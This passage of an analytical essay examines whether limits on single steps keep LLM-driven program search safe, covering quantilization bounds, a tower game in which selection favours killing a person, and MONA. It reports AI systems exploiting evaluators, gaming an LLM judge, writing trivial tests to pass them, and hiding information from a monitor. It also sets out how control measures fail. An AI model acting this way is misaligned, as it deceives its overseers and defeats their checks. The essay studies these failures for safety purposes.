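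Suppose that without any selection, one sequence in a trillion ends in disaster. If the system quantilizes only one of the steps, the risk is at most one in 100 billion. If it quantilizes all twenty, the formula gives a ceiling of 10⁸, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1. Quantilizing even six steps, the median length of the chains that Pelleriti and colleagues found in mathematical runs, raises the ceiling to a million times the original risk.

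This is a worst-case bound and doesn't predict harm. Only sequences that make the top tenth at every step get the full factor. If disastrous sequences score neither better nor worse than the others, selection leaves their probability at one in a trillion. In the ten-edit example of FunSearch's loop, selection made the finished program about 10²⁰ times more likely, but only because the score rose after every edit. Selection would not give the same boost to an exploit that needed ten edits and raised the score only after the last one.

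A much better guarantee is available if harm can only come from single steps. Suppose that in every situation the search reaches, the proposer's unselected chance of taking a harmful step is at most ε. Then T quantilized steps cause harm with probability at most

Tε/q

If ε is one in a billion, the chance of harm over twenty steps with q = 0.1 is at most one in five million. Program search makes both assumptions doubtful. The limit ε would have to hold even for prompts full of earlier winners, which may be unlike any that were tested. Harm can also come from a combination of steps. For example, one edit might store the expected answers in a variable to help with debugging, and a later edit might return that variable. A reviewer could reasonably approve the first edit, but together the two edits exploit the evaluator.

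*The murderous shortcut*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses a simple game to show how much depends on what a harmful step makes possible later. An agent builds a tower of N bricks beside a person. At each step it places a normal brick (probability 1/4), places a wobbly brick (1/4), kills the person while placing a brick (10⁻²⁰), or does nothing. Selection keeps only the runs in which every step added a brick and the tower stayed up.

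If wobbly bricks cause no trouble, killing the person brings almost no advantage and becomes likely only for towers of about 10²⁰ bricks. In a second version, the person knocks over any tower with a wobbly brick in it. Killing the person then makes wobbly bricks usable, which doubles the chance of success at every later step. After 75 steps, the doublings outweigh the tiny starting probability, and the person dies in more than 99% of the successful runs. The post describes its assumptions as unrealistic, and real harmful actions may not widen an agent's options so neatly. Still, the two versions have very different outcomes even though the proposer is equally safe at each step in both.

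### Whether the proposals were mild

The proposals may never have been mild. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing, which Gideoni and colleagues reproduce, gives the best known result as 2.635 and ends by asking for a better one. FunSearch's prompts list two earlier functions in order of score and have the language model write the next. Both systems are clearly designed to optimize at every step.

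In *DeltaEvolve*, Jiang, Ding and Zhu (2026) tested which part of such prompts matters by running an AlphaEvolve-style loop on five tasks with small OpenAI models. In one variant, the prompts kept the best earlier programs but left out their scores. Another variant included scores but picked the earlier programs at random. Higher numbers are better in every row.

| Task | Usual loop | Best programs, scores hidden | Random programs, scores shown |
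|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box optimization | 2.642 | 2.578 | 1.429 |
| Hexagon packing | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.786 |
| Finding a formula that fits data | 3.265 | 3.179 | 2.576 |
| Solving differential equations | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.803 |
| Fast convolution | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.550 |

Hiding the scores made little difference, while random examples made the results much worse. The proposer mostly seems to imitate and vary whatever good code it sees, which is just what one would expect of a language model. (The sequential method of Gideoni and colleagues did well with randomly picked examples, but it used a different model, and on several of its problems even independent sampling was enough.)

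The prompts did push the search forward, as the objection says, but mostly through the choice of examples. Each output can still be typical for its prompt. A rule that compares each output with what the proposer would normally write from the current prompt therefore won't flag any of them, because that prompt already reflects the evaluator's earlier choices. A designer could instead compare each output with what the proposer would have written from the original prompt, but that is a limit on the whole search rather than on individual steps.

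### Where the strength came from

Another objection is that, although the proposals were ordinary, most of the credit for the successes belongs to the search programs and the people who formulated the problems, not to repeated selection among the proposals. If so, the successes mainly show what numerical optimization can do once someone has described a problem well, which mathematicians already knew.

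Much of this is true, and it weakens the second premise. The number of rounds probably mattered less than a simple model of compounding suggests, at least on the easier problems. But it strengthens the conclusion, because a search program is itself a typical proposal, and a rule that checks only for typicality lets it through in the first round. If one mild step can contain a strong optimizer, a limit on each step can fail without a long chain of steps.

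People formulated each problem, which determined what kind of object the search could return. However hard a circle-packing program optimizes, it returns a list of 78 numbers, and a bad list harms nobody. People often set the direction too. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve makes as much use as it can of the advice in its prompt while keeping the gist of that advice. These were strong searches inside small spaces, so their good safety record is little evidence that an equally strong search would be safe if its outputs could send messages, spend money or change other software.

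### When the score is the goal

For cap sets, a larger valid set is better. The evaluator checks validity exactly and counts the vectors, so no amount of selection can make the score diverge from the goal. The same is true of finding ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. The best results of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are therefore examples of powerful search without Goodhart failure, and someone could fairly ask what they have to do with safety.

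This objection is right that the argument shows only that mild steps can add up to a powerful search. Concluding that the search is unsafe requires a further premise, that the evaluator has flaws the search can reach.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) explains why the strength of selection alone doesn't determine whether it does harm. A score that equals the true value plus a constant is wrong about every output but still ranks them correctly, so selecting by it does no harm, however strong the selection. In other cases, a small change in the proposer's behavior is enough to cause harm, because an exploit is close to what it normally does. The danger depends on whether the evaluator's errors favor outputs that the search can find.

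Searches do find such errors. AlphaEvolve exploited coarse numerical checks, and Sakana AI's system exploited a memory bug. *LCO* (2026), a paper on constraining this kind of loop, provides some evidence from ordinary text. It describes tests in which language models repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement. Without safeguards, the tweets became more toxic in 50% to 80% of runs, depending on the model. Random drift would also raise toxicity in about half of the runs, so the lower figure is no evidence, but the upper one is harder to explain by chance. The result fits the argument well, because a slightly ruder tweet is an ordinary thing for a model to write.

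Good results from tests on weak searches aren't very reassuring either. *Embedded Agency* warns that the adversarial form of Goodhart's law is hard to observe at low levels of optimization. If the system's own optimization produces the adversary, the adversary won't appear until that optimization is strong enough.

### Tasks without a reliable evaluator

Most things people want done have no quick and reliable evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve does best when it can gradually improve a smooth score and sometimes struggles otherwise. For a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, they could have counted how many touched, but a score based on the distances between the cylinders made the search faster and more successful because it rewarded near misses. Nobody knows how to write a score like that for a good school policy or a wise investment, so we may learn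 little about such tasks from the mathematical successes.

They are less informative, though, about what a search could achieve there. If the score gives no partial credit, feeding programs back saves few samples, and the huge factors in the calculations above do not arise.

But people who lack a reliable evaluator often use an unreliable one, such as a language model that grades answers. A search can then raise the grade substantially without improving at the task. Wahi describes a production system that identified defects and explained its reasoning. A small revision to the prompt raised a judge's acceptance rate for the explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. So the objection is a good reason to expect fewer brilliant results outside mathematics and programming, but it is also a reason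 to expect more exploits.

Formal proofs have widened the range of tasks with strong evaluators since 2025, mainly in software and mathematics, where people can state exactly what they want.

### What a designer could limit

If limits on single steps don't work, a designer could limit total selection by capping how much more likely the whole run can make any result, relative to the original prompt. With a cap of 20 bits, no result could become more than about a million times more likely. This amounts to quantilizing the entire search once, so the bound no longer multiplies with each round.

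The cap would greatly reduce the search's capability. In the ten-edit example, each edit takes about 6.6 bits of selection, so the search would have to stop after three edits. A single round of a million independent samples is already close to the cap, so staying under it means giving up most of what iteration adds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects that limiting the amount of optimization in general would significantly reduce performance, because such a limit restricts all of an agent's planning equally, and doesn't expect the benefits to justify the loss.

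Total selection is also hard to measure. Calculating how much less likely the final program was at the start requires the original probability of every program that does the same job, and sampling can't estimate a probability as small as one in 10²⁰. A designer can instead count log₂ n bits for each round of n samples, which is safe but so cautious that it stops a search after four rounds of 20 samples. The GreaterWrong wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A cap on bits also doesn't protect against common flaws, because ten bits are enough to select an exploit that the proposer writes once in a thousand samples.

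Limiting the number of rounds is much easier. On some problems it would barely worsen the results, because the later rounds mostly adjust numerical settings. On others the last rounds matter most, as they did when FunSearch completed its admissible set of 3,003 vectors.

Osogami proposes a gradual version for agents. Regulators would let an agent take T actions in a row without human involvement once they know that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. One advantage is that an agent's actions are easy to record, unlike the state of the outside world. The tower game illustrates how well this might work. In its dangerous version, the chance that a successful run includes a killing is about 1 in 22,000 at 50 steps, 4% at 60 and 98% at 70. The odds only double with each step, so a regulator who extended the limit one step at a time would get some warning. But noticing a risk of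 1 in 22,000 takes tens of thousands of test runs, and the agent might behave differently in a test. Counting steps also fails when one step can launch a whole search program.

That suggests limiting the compute each candidate program can use. Evaluators already do this for practical reasons. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 seconds to one would let each program try only a thousandth as many constructions. AlphaEvolve would probably lose many of its best irregular constructions, such as the function with 50,000 steps.

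But a time limit on each program doesn't limit the total. In search mode, every program continues from the best construction so far, so 5,000 programs with 1,000 seconds each add up to about 58 days of computing on one problem. Osogami raises this problem for agents in general, since one run can store its results for another to use. Several copies can also work in parallel. A compute limit would have to cover the whole project and everything it reuses, and even then a more efficient model could do more within it.

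Designers could also restrict **what the system feeds back**. Without feedback, the search becomes a single round of n samples, and no result can become more than n times more likely than it was in one sample. Removing feedback doesn't hurt performance on problems that independent sampling already solves, but it hurts a great deal on the rest, such as FunSearch's admissible sets. Partial restrictions look less useful. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, hiding the scores barely weakened the search, so it can't have made the search much milder, and feeding back random examples removed much of the search's ability.

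One advantage of feedback is that people can read the text, compare versions and undo a change, none of which is easy with a model's weights. Wahi makes this point about prompts that a system keeps and reuses. But people may not be able to predict what a change will do. A one-sentence hint completely changed AlphaEvolve's results on Nikodym sets, so limiting the length of edits would be a poor way to limit behavior.

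The last option is to let the search run freely and restrict which outputs people act on. For mathematics this sacrifices very little capability, because a cap set does nothing until someone uses it, and checking it is much easier than finding it. Google took a similar approach with its scheduling rule for data centers, which can only rank machines that other software has already approved. The drawbacks are the time spent on checking and the loss of any good result that nobody can check.

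This option has a gap too. The evaluator has to run each candidate before anyone reviews it, so a harmful program could do damage while running unless the evaluator isolates it from other systems. The approach also suits agents poorly. An agent that sends emails or makes purchases acts thousands of times before it produces a final result, so someone would have to judge the steps along the way.

### Judging steps by foresight

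*Process supervision* means rewarding a system for the quality of its individual steps instead of only for the final result. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) notes that this gives more frequent feedback and may be harder to game, but that models can learn to game whatever monitors their steps.

Rewarding steps isn't enough if training still maximizes the total. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose the action that maximizes

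r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the current step and the rest are the rewards it can expect later. A first step that makes later rewards easier to get is therefore worth taking, even if its only use is to corrupt the later evaluations.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a method that removes this incentive. It maximizes only

r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is an overseer's approval of the current step. The overseer tries to predict how useful the step will be, without seeing what it leads to. This is *myopic optimization*, because training ignores all later rewards. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

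In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests and another for passing them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on good tests that it hadn't written. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were much better. In another experiment, ordinary training taught a model to hide an applicant's nationality in its notes on a loan application, so that it could use the information without alerting a monitor. MONA prevented this as well.

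Writing an easy but correct test is harmless by itself, but the model still combined it with a trivial program when each step was scored separately. Removing the later reward from the first decision helped. The same change would work in the tower game. If a system accepted each step only for adding a sound brick, killing the person would bring no advantage, and the chance of a killing over 75 steps would stay at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

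The evidence is limited. Farquhar and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke such failures, and the two experiments with language models had only two steps each. A third experiment had more steps but used a simple grid world. MONA can't prevent an exploit that takes a single step, such as flattering a user. It removes an incentive to misbehave but doesn't guarantee good behavior.

The overseer must also base approval on its own predictions rather than on observed outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step exploits can return when approval depends on outcomes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) notes that with enough dependence on outcomes, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

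MONA's main drawback is that the system won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues cite a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which top players took for a blunder until the game was over. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they consider the present risks too limited to justify the loss.

For program search, that loss would be severe. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve keep an edit because it worked when the evaluator ran it, whether or not anyone could have predicted that. People worked out the structure of FunSearch's 512-vector cap set only after the search had found it. If an overseer had to choose edits only by predicting which would work, the search would mostly find what the overseer could already have suggested.

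A compromise would be to let the evaluator choose among the edits but give the overseer a veto. This would keep more of the capability and block steps that look dangerous in advance. But the surviving edits would be those that score well and get past the overseer, so over many rounds the search would also select for edits that the overseer wrongly allows.
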